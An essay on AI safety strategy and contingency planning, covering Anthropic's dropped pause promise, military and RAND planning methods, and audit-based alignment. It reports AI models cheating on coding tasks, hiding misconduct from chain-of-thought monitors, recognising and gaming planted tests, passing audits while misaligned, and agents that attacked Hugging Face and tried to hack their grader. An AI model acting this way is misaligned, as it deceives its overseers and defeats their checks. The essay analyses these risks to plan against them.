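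Anthropic's other publications support the same conclusion. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures success by five pillars, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Nobody could meet that standard in the pessimistic scenario. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that current models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which is the same difficulty that Anthropic's 2023 document described hopes of overcoming. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published later that month, attributes several incidents with Anthropic's models to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

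People who work on alignment at Anthropic disagree about how to read the evidence. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives substantial probability to the hard worlds and finds little evidence against alignment being a problem on the scale of the Apollo programme. *Alignment is not solved* is more hopeful. Its author became nervous in 2025 when early versions of one model showed record rates of deception, but now sees solid evidence that developers can manage such problems as they scale up reinforcement learning. That evidence comes mainly from automated audits, in which one AI tries to make another misbehave and a third judges the result. The author considers these audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

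Critics outside Anthropic doubt that its overall strategy is diversified. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers a single plan from the company's actions: build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, as fast as possible, spend its lead on alignment research, and then use much stronger AI for one decisive act to secure the world. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the company is a great asset if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods. If they are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

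These criticisms don't contradict the 2023 document, which was about research projects, not the company's whole strategy. Anthropic can study interpretability, oversight and training methods in parallel and still need all of them to produce results before a rival overtakes it. If that requires a lead of several months, and the chance of having one is 20%, no mix of projects that depend on the lead can succeed more than 20% of the time. Another such project would improve the company's prospects less than work that is useful even without a lead, such as cheap safety methods that rivals would adopt or evidence that persuades governments to slow everyone down.

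## Contingency planning: assumptions, warning signs and when to switch

A company whose safety strategy depends on a lead of several months has to notice if the lead disappears and have a fallback plan. Military planners have long dealt with this problem because they expect an enemy to upset their plans.

The American military's joint planning manual, JP 5-0, calls such preparations branches and sequels. A branch is an option built into an operation in case events depart from the main plan, such as giving a force a different mission or sending it in another direction. A sequel is a later operation that depends on how the present one ends, so planners prepare for success, stalemate and defeat. Since a 2017 revision, the manual has treated contingency plans as branches of the ongoing campaigns that commanders conduct below the level of war. These plans should include ways to calm a crisis and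 return to the campaign.

A team that tests a new AI model before its company uses it could prepare in the same way. If the company brings the launch forward by a month, the team's branch might be a shorter set of tests. Its sequels would cover what to do if the model passes, fails, or gets ambiguous results, which are the counterpart of stalemate. A team that has planned only for a pass or a fail will have to improvise if the results are ambiguous.

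### A detailed plan for the wrong war

Between the world wars, the US Army and Navy planned mainly for a war with Japan, in War Plan Orange. The Army would hold Manila Bay in the Philippines until the fleet arrived, and the fleet would then defeat Japan by cutting its sea routes. Morton writes in *Germany First*, a US Army history, that planners revised Orange at least half a dozen times between 1924 and 1938 and even considered the possibility of a surprise air attack on Pearl Harbor. A British naval officer who read the Navy's plans in October 1940 found their detail astonishing (Doyle, *The U.S. Navy and War Plan Orange, 1933-1940*, 1980).

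Orange was based on the assumption that the United States and Japan would fight each other without allies. Morton thinks this was reasonable for most of the period. By late 1937 it no longer was, because Germany, Italy and Japan had formed a pact. That November the Joint Board, the senior committee of the two services, judged the plan "unsound in general" and "wholly inapplicable to present conditions".

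The services then had to agree on a replacement. Army planners wanted to defend the west coast and the triangle between Alaska, Hawaii and Panama, while Navy planners still wanted to attack across the Pacific. Their joint committee split twice, and two senior officers had to write a compromise. Their plan of February 1938 had what planners now call a branch. American forces would first take up a defensive position. If an attack came in the Atlantic, they could meet it, and if none came, the Navy would advance against Japan.

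In June 1939 the Joint Board ordered five plans for different situations and called them Rainbow.

| Plan | Major allies | Main effort |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow 1 | None | Defend the Western Hemisphere as far south as Brazil; stay on the defensive in the Pacific |
| Rainbow 2 | Britain and France | Attack across the Pacific |
| Rainbow 3 | None | Defend the hemisphere, with an early advance into the western Pacific |
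| Rainbow 4 | None | Defend the whole hemisphere, including southern South America |
| Rainbow 5 | Britain and France | Send forces to Africa or Europe to defeat Germany and Italy; stay on the defensive in the Pacific |

Rainbow 2 seemed the best fit when war began in Europe, and Army planners had written four drafts of it by April 1940. In May, as Germany overran France, they turned to Rainbow 4, which had been their lowest priority a month earlier, and finished it within weeks.

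Rainbow 4 included a trigger for mobilisation. The planners estimated that the Axis could attack the Western Hemisphere within six months of capturing the British or French fleet, and that the United States needed six months to mobilise. They concluded that the loss of either fleet would automatically set the date of mobilisation. The trigger was clear but left no margin for delay. In June, with the fate of the French fleet still in doubt, the heads of the Army and Navy approved immediate mobilisation in principle. President Roosevelt refused because he expected Britain to hold out, which it did.

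In November 1940 Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, wrote a memorandum setting out four choices for the United States: (A) concentrate on defending the hemisphere, (B) prepare to attack Japan, (C) send as much help as possible to both Europe and the Far East, or (D) prepare for an offensive in the Atlantic as Britain's ally and stay on the defensive in the Pacific. He recommended D, so the memorandum became known as "Plan Dog", after the military code word for that letter. He argued that American security depended on Britain's survival and that Britain couldn't defeat Germany alone. The main disadvantage was that Japan would be freer to expand. Stark also asked for at least outline plans for other situations. After talks with the British, the planners revised the war plan Rainbow 5 to follow a similar strategy. They finished it in April 1941, and it was in force when Japan attacked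 that December.

An earlier exercise had prepared the planners for this choice. In the 1920s and early 1930s they had studied a war against Britain and Japan together, called Red-Orange. Everybody considered such a war unlikely, as the opening line of a 1923 Army draft acknowledged. But the exercise forced them to decide which ocean came first if they couldn't attack in both, and they chose the Atlantic. Morton considers the experience immensely useful for the Second World War. An implausible scenario can therefore be worth a little study if it raises a problem that the main plan leaves out. However, Morton knew which war eventually came, and it is easy to overlook studies from the same period that helped nobody.

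Plan Dog came three years after the Joint Board's verdict on Orange. Safety researchers may not have that long to change plans, because the AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027.

### RAND's five steps

As the Cold War ended, RAND developed a method for the US Army that begins with the assumptions behind an existing plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps.

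Suppose an institute with 20 researchers is building a monitor that reads AI agents' chain of thought and flags signs of sabotage. The institute wants a leading AI company to adopt the monitor by mid-2028.

The first step is to list the plan's assumptions and pick out the important ones. Dewar and colleagues count an assumption as important if its failure would lead to significant changes in the plan. Dewar calls such assumptions load-bearing in his 2002 book, *Assumption-Based Planning*. Dewar's team at RAND found 23 assumptions in an Army concept for future warfare, eight of which nobody had stated. One was that the Army would fight alongside other nations. This wasn't load-bearing, because the Army would operate in much the same way without them. But the concept would be in serious trouble if the Army's long-range weapons didn't work.

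Planners can identify an organisation's assumptions more easily from its choices than from its aspirations. An army's preference for attack over defence implies a belief about its enemies, while a promise of excellent soldiers tells planners little. RAND got poor results when it applied the method to a list of everything the Army would buy with unlimited money, because nobody had yet made a difficult choice. The imaginary institute should therefore look for its assumptions in its staffing. If 18 of its 20 researchers study chains of thought and only two study what agents do, the institute is relying on the chain of thought to stay informative. If the monitor works on anybody's models, the plan doesn't rely on American companies staying ahead of China.

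Some assumptions are awkward to write down. The Army's concept assumed that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years. An AI company might find it just as awkward to record that its safety plan assumes it should keep building frontier models.

In the second step, planners find which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could break them before the end of the planning period. They consider what could happen, not only what they expect. RAND asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and having to advise the Army on its role. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, and these showed which changes they thought mattered. Dewar and colleagues think outsiders may do this step better than insiders, who are needed mainly for the first step.

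The other three steps are to define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. A shaping action tries to control whether the assumption fails, while a hedging action prepares for its failure. People who plan a picnic can't stop the rain, but they can hedge by clearing a space indoors. The institute's results might look like this:

| Load-bearing assumption | What could break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
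|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' reasoning shows what they are doing | Training that rewards harmless-looking reasoning | Agents hide misconduct in over 10% of planted tests | Persuade developers to change the training | Train six more people to monitor actions |
| A leading company gives the institute access | The company keeps its best models internal | The company refuses access to a new model | Sign a contract that covers future models | Adapt the monitor to openly published models |
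| AI research is not automated before mid-2028 | Faster progress | A company reports that AI does most of its research unaided | None within the institute's power | Finish a simple version within three months |

A signpost has to be clear. Dewar and colleagues give the example of the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman. One peacekeeping mission wouldn't prove it, and even seven in a row would leave room for doubt. The institute's 10% threshold looks more precise, but its reliability depends on the number of tests. If agents actually hide misconduct 5% of the time and the institute runs 20 tests a month, it has about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With 200 tests a month, the chance is about 1%.

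Signposts also have to be genuine, because an enemy can send false signals. A scheming AI that recognises a planted test can behave well until the test is over, so the institute's first signpost is least reliable in the case the institute most needs to detect. The institute could add a second signpost that doesn't depend on how the agents behave in tests, such as a developer's decision to start training models on how their reasoning looks.

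To find hedges, planners imagine in detail that an assumption has already failed and work out what they would wish they had done. The oil company Shell did this when considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The project assumed high gas prices, so Shell's planners imagined a Soviet Union that opened up to the West and sold cheap gas to Europe. Their signposts included the rise of reformers such as Mikhail Gorbachev. As hedges, Shell cut the cost of the platform and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months before. The story comes from Peter Schwartz, a leading advocate of such methods, and people are more likely to retell stories of hedges that succeeded.

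No organisation can carry out every hedge at once, and Dewar and colleagues offer a test for deciding which can wait. Planners can delay an action if they could complete it between a warning and the failure or, when there will be no warning, quickly enough after the failure. Any other action is a candidate for starting now. If retraining the six researchers takes six months and a new model could make the monitor useless within four months of the first warning, the institute should start retraining them now. A public statement that the monitor no longer works can wait, because it takes only a week to write.

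Dewar and colleagues advise planners to study each failure separately because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations. That advice is risky in AI safety, where one development can break several assumptions at once. Dewar and colleagues allow exceptions, and the institute should probably make one for its second and third assumptions, because a company that had automated its research might be less willing to give outsiders its best models.

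They also concede that no one can prove in the short term that a planning method works. They judge theirs by whether planners find it useful, which is a low standard because people can find a method useful without making better decisions. The main argument for the method is that the institute could fill in the method's table in a few days.

### Scenarios when forecasts are poor

In a 2024 post for Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke argues that people who work on AI governance can't rely on forecasts. AI experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but the transition to advanced AI has no precedent. One analysis of a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress found that the predictions narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, experts and superforecasters debated the risk of extinction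 from AI for months without converging.

Katzke recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. Planners choose a few strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which strategy is best, and combine their possible values into scenarios. For example, three timelines for human-level AI (in about five years, in about 20, or not in the foreseeable future) and three levels of alignment difficulty produce nine scenarios. Planners then judge each strategy in every scenario.

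Considering the parameters together can change which value of each one seems best. Someone might prefer human-level AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, because the extra time would help with alignment. But if alignment is easy, the earlier date could be better, since aligned AI might reduce other dangers.

The number of scenarios soon becomes unmanageable as parameters are added. Katzke puts the limit for reasoning through them directly at four to six parameters. One study of European competition law had 486 combinations and examined each parameter separately instead. Another study, with 14 parameters, had about 15 million combinations. At an hour each, the 486 would take one person about 12 working weeks and the 15 million more than 7,000 years. A survey of experts reduced the 15 million to four, but this brought back the expert judgement that scenario planning was supposed to rely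 on less.

Scenario planning can still be of some use when experts disagree about when AI will arrive, because they may agree about what would follow from an early date. But it can't remove the need for forecasts. If one strategy does well in some scenarios and another does well in the rest, planners have to decide which scenarios are more likely or find a rule for choosing between the strategies that doesn't need probabilities.

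### Expected value or smallest regret

One such rule is minimax regret. An option's regret in a given world is how much less it achieves there than the best option would. The planner finds each option's largest possible regret and chooses the option with the smallest one.

Suppose a funder can support one of three programmes, and these invented scores show how much good each would do in three possible worlds.

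| Programme | Treaty (60%) | Race (30%) | Unaligned systems in use (10%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty research | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6.6 | 6 |
| Urgent alignment work | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5.7 | 5 |
| Emergency response | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 7 |

Treaty research has the highest expected value (0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.6). But in a race it scores 2 and urgent alignment work scores 8, a regret of 6. The largest regret for urgent alignment work is 5, in the treaty world, where it scores 5 and treaty research scores 10. Urgent alignment work is therefore the minimax regret choice.

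Expected value is the better rule if the funder has reasonable evidence for the probabilities and the scores measure what matters. Under minimax regret, the funder would still choose urgent alignment work if the treaty were 99% certain, which would be hard to justify. Minimax regret is easier to defend if the funder has no basis for any probabilities, or if a board has to act together and its members' estimates of the treaty's probability range from 10% to 90%.

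Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option that it doesn't select can still change the result. Suppose a proposed publicity campaign would score 12 in the treaty world but do harm in the others, scoring −3 in a race and −2 with unaligned systems in use. Neither rule selects it. But urgent alignment work now has a regret of 7 in the treaty world, while the largest regret for treaty research is still 6, so the choice under minimax regret switches to treaty research.

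People who can't agree on a treaty's exact probability may still agree on enough to use expected value. If a race stays three times as likely as the world with unaligned systems in use, treaty research has the higher expected value whenever the treaty's probability is above 51%, so the board only has to decide whether the probability is above or below that threshold. Plan A's designers give something like their deal a 5–20% chance, and in that range both rules favor urgent alignment work.

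If the funder can divide the money and the scores rise in proportion to spending, a split gives a smaller maximum regret than any single programme. Giving 41% to treaty research, 34% to urgent alignment work and 25% to emergency response reduces the largest regret to about 3.5. It also lowers the expected value to 5.5, about one point below that of treaty research alone, so funders who trust their probabilities have no reason to split the money.

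### Why people switch late

A threshold such as 51% could trigger a change of plans, but people who switch have to find new partners, learn new skills and abandon work in progress. Suppose switching lowers the score by one point in every world. Treaty researchers should then switch only if the treaty's probability falls below about 41%, and people doing urgent alignment work should move to the treaty only if it rises above about 61%. Between those figures, both groups should continue their current work, even if they agree about the evidence.

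Beyond that range, people may still wait too long because a vague trigger lets them explain away each piece of bad news. Treaty researchers who have agreed to switch "if negotiations fail" can treat every breakdown as a delay. A better trigger might be that either government rules out inspections of its own data centres and doesn't change its position within six months. Some vagueness is unavoidable because governments can fail to cooperate in ways that nobody listed, so planners can also set a date to review the whole plan, even if no signpost has appeared.

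Sunk costs are another reason for delay. Suppose the institute has spent three years on its monitor, and another year would give it a 10% chance of success, while a year on a different method would give it 15%. The institute should switch, since it can't get the three years back. But if those years have raised the monitor's chance of success to 30%, it should continue. Past effort matters only through what it makes possible now. People find this hard to judge when their reputations depend on the project, so somebody else should watch the signposts. Dewar and colleagues recommend using outsiders where they have better access to the evidence, and outsiders would also have less reason to protect the plan.

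Skills are a harder obstacle to overcome because people need time to learn the new work after the decision to switch. Suppose the institute's 20 researchers have 12 months left when they abandon the monitor. Twelve of them can retrain in two months, but the other eight need nine months. Together they can do 144 person-months of useful work (12 × 10 + 8 × 3). If they switch six months later, only the first twelve will finish retraining in time, and they will have four months each, or 48 person-months. The delay would therefore lose two thirds of the useful work.

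Some hedges are more valuable than they look. Six people who spend one day a week on a second method take little time away from the main plan, and they can teach the method to their colleagues if the main plan fails.

### What would count as repeated failure?

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay that gives one researcher's own views, includes an instruction to change plans. The author expects that when the first AI systems with the skills of human experts arrive, nobody will understand alignment well enough to get it right by theory alone. The essay therefore proposes ways to catch mistakes, much as bumpers along a bowling lane keep the ball out of the gutter. The developer trains a model, then audits it with perhaps half a dozen largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds signs of misalignment,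 researchers look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again.

They repeat this until the model appears well aligned. If they are "repeatedly failing in consistent ways", they should change plans and explain as best they can why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

The essay doesn't specify how many failures are enough. A simple example shows why the number matters. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer's training method can work. If it can, each attempt produces an aligned model 40% of the time, and if it can't, every model is misaligned. Aligned models always pass the audits, and misaligned ones pass 5% of the time.

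| First attempt that passes | Chance beforehand that the method can work | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 83% |
| 3rd | 26% | 70% |
| 6th | 7% | 37% |
| 11th | 1% | 5% |

After five failures, the method probably doesn't work, and a model that passes on the sixth attempt is more likely to be a misaligned model that the audits missed than an aligned one. A developer that kept trying until a model passed would be selecting for models that can beat its audits. According to the essay, this danger limits the number of safe attempts, and the limit depends on the audits. Two or three weak audits might become unreliable after a handful of attempts, while a full set of excellent ones might remain reliable for thousands. The model's calculations are consistent with this. If only one misaligned model in 10,000 could pass, one that passed on the sixth attempt would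 still have a more than 99% chance of being aligned. But nobody knows the real pass rate, and the attempts wouldn't be independent.

"Consistent ways" is just as hard to define. Before releasing Claude 3.7, Anthropic found in tests that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and changes to the training only partly fixed this. In August 2026 the company attributed several incidents partly to its models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These could be one failure that returned in a more serious form, or two separate problems. The condition also excludes models that fail differently each time, although that could mean each fix only replaces one kind of misbehaviour with another.

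The essay is clearer about what should make developers doubt the bumpers themselves. Examples include a model that reasons carefully about how to evade several tests, and one that misbehaves in a staged situation while tools for examining its internal workings find nothing wrong. If Mills's sources are right about hidden reasoning in the strongest internal models, those models come close to the first example. In that case, developers should stop relying on the affected audits until researchers have repaired or replaced them, because retraining the model against the same audits could make the problem worse.

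Competition weakens the trigger further. The author wants developers to investigate more risks, and in more depth, if they have reasonable assurance that rivals aren't taking much greater ones. This is understandable, but a warning sign may then lead to less action during a race, when developers are also most likely to make mistakes. OpenAI's rule of August 2026 avoids this problem for single incidents by requiring a pause if nobody can dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. A developer could adopt a similar rule for its strategy. Before training began, it could set a maximum number of attempts, define what counts as the same failure, and name people outside the training team to decide whether the limit had been reached. It would also need to specify which plan it would switch to.

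### Do large research programmes need plans?

Some people in AI safety doubt that planning of this kind helps. In their experience, it suits projects of up to about ten person-years but not large, complex programmes, where nobody foresees the important discoveries. A related view is that safety work needs a playbook more than a plan. People would try several measures that each help a little on their own, such as better security and standards, and do more of whatever works.

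Others reply that the largest programmes, such as Apollo and the Manhattan Project, probably had a high-level roadmap early on. Such a roadmap would list the main technical problems and some plausible solutions to try, even if researchers later discarded all of those solutions. The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. The authorities had an early list of five ways to produce fissile material, but a detailed plan built around the centrifuge, one of the favourites, would have failed within a year.

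Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan is already a roadmap by this looser standard. The remaining dispute is over whether it covers the hardest problem, aligning systems far more capable than people. A company can reasonably leave that problem open, but its leaders and the public should know that it has. Otherwise they may treat the plan as a reason to keep building such systems.

The objection is strongest against plans like Orange, which specified a whole war in advance. It is weaker against a list of the assumptions a plan depends on, because writing one doesn't require predicting a discovery. People who follow a playbook need such a list too, because they can't do more of what works unless they have decided what would show that something isn't working.

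## A preferred strategy that partly failed: the 2024 plan

In April 2026 a safety researcher published *Have we already lost?*, a series that described the plan many people in the field had followed since 2024 and assessed how much of it had survived. The series concluded that the field had not lost, although several parts of the plan had failed. The author wrote it very quickly and with hindsight, so what had already gone wrong may have shaped its list of assumptions. But much of the account can be checked against company documents and later events.

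### The plan and its four assumptions

The first step was to gain time. AI companies would promise in advance to stop if their models became too dangerous for their existing safeguards, and governments might draw similar red lines. A less attractive option was for a careful company to get many months ahead and then use its lead to work on safety.

The second step was to build AI that could speed up research, and to align or control it well enough to get useful work from it. Improvised methods would be enough if they worked on models that made researchers two or three times as productive. The third step was to turn that work into technical and policy solutions for superintelligence. This step received the least effort, and many people hoped to improvise it too.

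The author lists four assumptions:

1. Nobody could halt AI development soon, but there might be enough political will for conditional commitments that would allow a pause once the danger was real.
2. Researchers had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without help from AI.
3. They could get a lot of useful work from fairly weak AI systems, even if their methods would not work on stronger ones.
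4. They could specify the technical problems well enough to hand them to AI, even if it was good only at tasks that are easy to specify or check.

The plan led to four investments. People put great effort into Anthropic, which could do technical research, pioneer voluntary commitments and give the community a say in decisions. They developed evaluations (tests of what models can do), partly to build political will and partly because a conditional commitment is useless if nobody can tell when the condition holds. They worked on alignment and control methods for existing models. They also explored approaches that were not yet practical, such as mechanistic interpretability, so that AI could later do much of the work on them.

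One commenter objected that this plan belonged to one group, the people around a Berkeley research centre called Constellation, and that others had deliberately kept different plans alive. ControlAI's campaign to inform lawmakers directly, which *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* promotes, supports the objection because it didn't rely on company policies. Another commenter disliked the series' definition of losing as the point where doom is outside the community's control, because other people might still change course. Events later in 2026 partly bore this out.

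### How the promise to pause disappeared

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The policy said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI. The April series, whose author had helped write an early proposal for such policies, describes most of the others as less strict. Many don't mention withdrawing a model from use.

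Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive gave TIME the same reason, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

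According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely saw this as a broken commitment. But the promise had been weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception in October 2024, sixteen months before the company dropped the promise. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

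Anthropic made smaller changes in between. According to the policy's changelog, in March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic had a technical reason for each change. For the second, it argued that the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address didn't depend much on the few employees able to steal a model. Anyone who read the revisions one at a time could reasonably have taken them for routine updates.

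Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's record when it announced the new version. It found that the policy had led the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish their own frameworks.

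The thresholds did much less to create agreement about risk. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

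The commitments therefore worked as a way to get safeguards that were practical for a company. They failed as a way to stop a company when safeguards became too burdensome, and this happened before anybody had tested them, since Anthropic said in February that it had not yet faced a choice between pausing alone and falling behind. Williams and Freund think honesty about this is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they note that it kept its existing safeguards. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

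Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay both depend on what its competitors do. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay if it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and it doesn't. The first promise, to use a lead for safety, is the 2024 plan's less attractive way to gain time, and it has lasted longer than the preferred one.

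A model counts as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone would raise the speed to about 1.8 times the old rate. If METR used a comparable baseline, the threshold is close. Even if a model reached it, the promise to spend a lead would require no delay if a rival was about to build a similar model. Anthropic also revised the policy three more times between 2 April and 26 May 2026, so planners shouldn't rely on its exact wording.

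### Politics, speed, research and talent

The author saw the November 2024 US election as the start of AI governance in "hard mode". The new administration opposed or revoked many of the measures that had seemed promising, and antagonised allies whose cooperation an international agreement would need. It also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the author described as a failed negotiating tactic. Anthropic similarly found in its February review that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level, where competitiveness and growth came first.

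A commenter thought the community had made this worse by insulting the administration and missing chances to win allies. For example, when tests suggested that leading models had racial biases, Anthropic could have gained credibility on the right by publicly correcting those biases. This is speculative, but it suggests that safety advocates had some influence over the political outcome.

Progress was also faster than the plan allowed for. In March 2025 METR published a graph showing that the length of tasks AI could complete was growing exponentially, and over the next year the trend held or accelerated. The author concluded that nobody could rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. Windows on Theory (2026), a blog with a contributor from OpenAI, described exponential improvement in both capabilities and revenue in early 2026. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*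 that models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now produced most of the code at the largest AI developers. Every step of the plan needed time, but the four assumptions don't mention speed, so having enough time was what RAND would call an unstated assumption.

The more ambitious technical research had not produced major results either. The author mentions mechanistic interpretability, work by the Alignment Research Center on getting models to reveal what they know, and singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. Another example is the attempt to build an AI scientist that has no goals of its own. Researchers are still working on all of these. The plan did not rely on them to solve alignment on their own, so slow progress did less damage than the loss of the promise to pause. It is unclear whether these programmes have failed or are only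 late, because the plan set no date for results.

The last complaint is that talent became concentrated at Anthropic. In 2024 the company employed more of the field's talent, weighted by skill, than any other organisation, but still a minority of it. By 2026, the author estimates, it employed the majority, and the safety community was no longer truly independent.

Commenters called this an exaggeration, since many safety organisations have nothing to do with Anthropic. One suggested a narrower claim, that organisations without close ties to a leading company can't affect events much. They thought this was probably false for governance, forecasting and public opinion but plausible for technical work. Another gave two reasons why it might hold for technical work. Many worrying behaviours don't appear in small models, and companies publish some of their findings late or never, so an outsider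 who discovers something may only be repeating what a company has already done internally.

Nobody in the discussion counted the researchers, and a skill-weighted majority is hard to verify, so the narrower claim is better supported. The concentration also came partly from the plan itself, which included advice to invest in Anthropic. A larger safety staff helps if the company's lead is the main source of extra time. The danger is that many researchers will make the same mistake if Anthropic is wrong about an important question or judges it with profit in mind.

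A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* suspects that money and career hopes already lead some people to defend AI companies. The commenter points out that people worried about engineered viruses don't found virology companies to contain viruses better than their competitors. The comparison is imperfect, because a safety researcher may need access to a frontier model, while a biosecurity expert rarely needs to make a new virus, but it does show how unusual it is for people worried about a technology to found companies that build it. After February 2026, many of the people best qualified to judge whether the promise to pause should have been kept were working for the company that had dropped it.

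### How the reasons for hope held up

The author still had several reasons to hope in April. Hardly anyone wants to die because of misaligned AI. American voters were sceptical of AI, though mostly because of jobs and electricity. Most government safety institutes and company safety teams had survived. Fast progress had also made the danger more concrete. For example, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public because people could use it to exploit weaknesses in software. The author also saw a benefit in America's quarrels with Europe, since European governments might now be willing to act against a dangerous American project.

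Two reasons were new since 2024. Anthropic's best models had caught up with OpenAI's even though Anthropic had less computing power, so plans that relied on its lead looked more plausible. Improvised alignment methods had also kept working at higher levels of capability than some people expected. Models were bad at acting covertly, nobody had seen them deliberately sabotage their developers' work, and their written reasoning was fairly honest, at least at OpenAI.

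Readers were less hopeful. One feared that AI would become a partisan issue before the 2028 primaries, that violence against AI executives would discredit the cause, and that what voters want might do little to prevent extinction. Another asked what a European leader could do to slow Anthropic. This reader's best suggestion was for the Netherlands to refuse to supply the equipment that chipmakers in Taiwan depend on, which would slow the growth of computing power but leave existing chips running.

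The second new reason weakened within months. Amodei describes the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. This is much closer to coordinated, goal-directed behaviour than anything the author had seen in April, though it doesn't prove that the agents had lasting hidden goals. If Mills's sources are right about hidden reasoning in the strongest internal models, the evidence from written reasoning is also weaker.

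The hope about Anthropic's position held up better. By September even a critic, Karpf (2026), wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race. This helps a plan that depends on Anthropic's lead. A leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, but it also speeds up the whole field, a drawback Amodei acknowledges.

### From one company's promise to calls for a common limit

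On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

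ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the employees' statement as a demand to slow down, but the statement asks for the means to slow down in case people need them. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories want government action that would let everybody do it together. Anthropic had cited the same problem in February as a reason to drop a promise. Williams and Freund had already argued in the spring that Anthropic's own logic required it to push harder for regulation.

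In September Amodei went further and proposed slowing progress in three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees' access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, though such agreements are in some cases legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments would seek whatever agreement with authoritarian governments they could verify. Anthropic immediately and unilaterally committed to the first step.

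According to Karpf, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed. Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when the proposal came from the leading company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. The writer Stephen Downes doubted that the measures matched the danger described in Amodei's essay, which warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Evaluators inside a company can report such a swarm, but they or a regulator would need the power to stop it.

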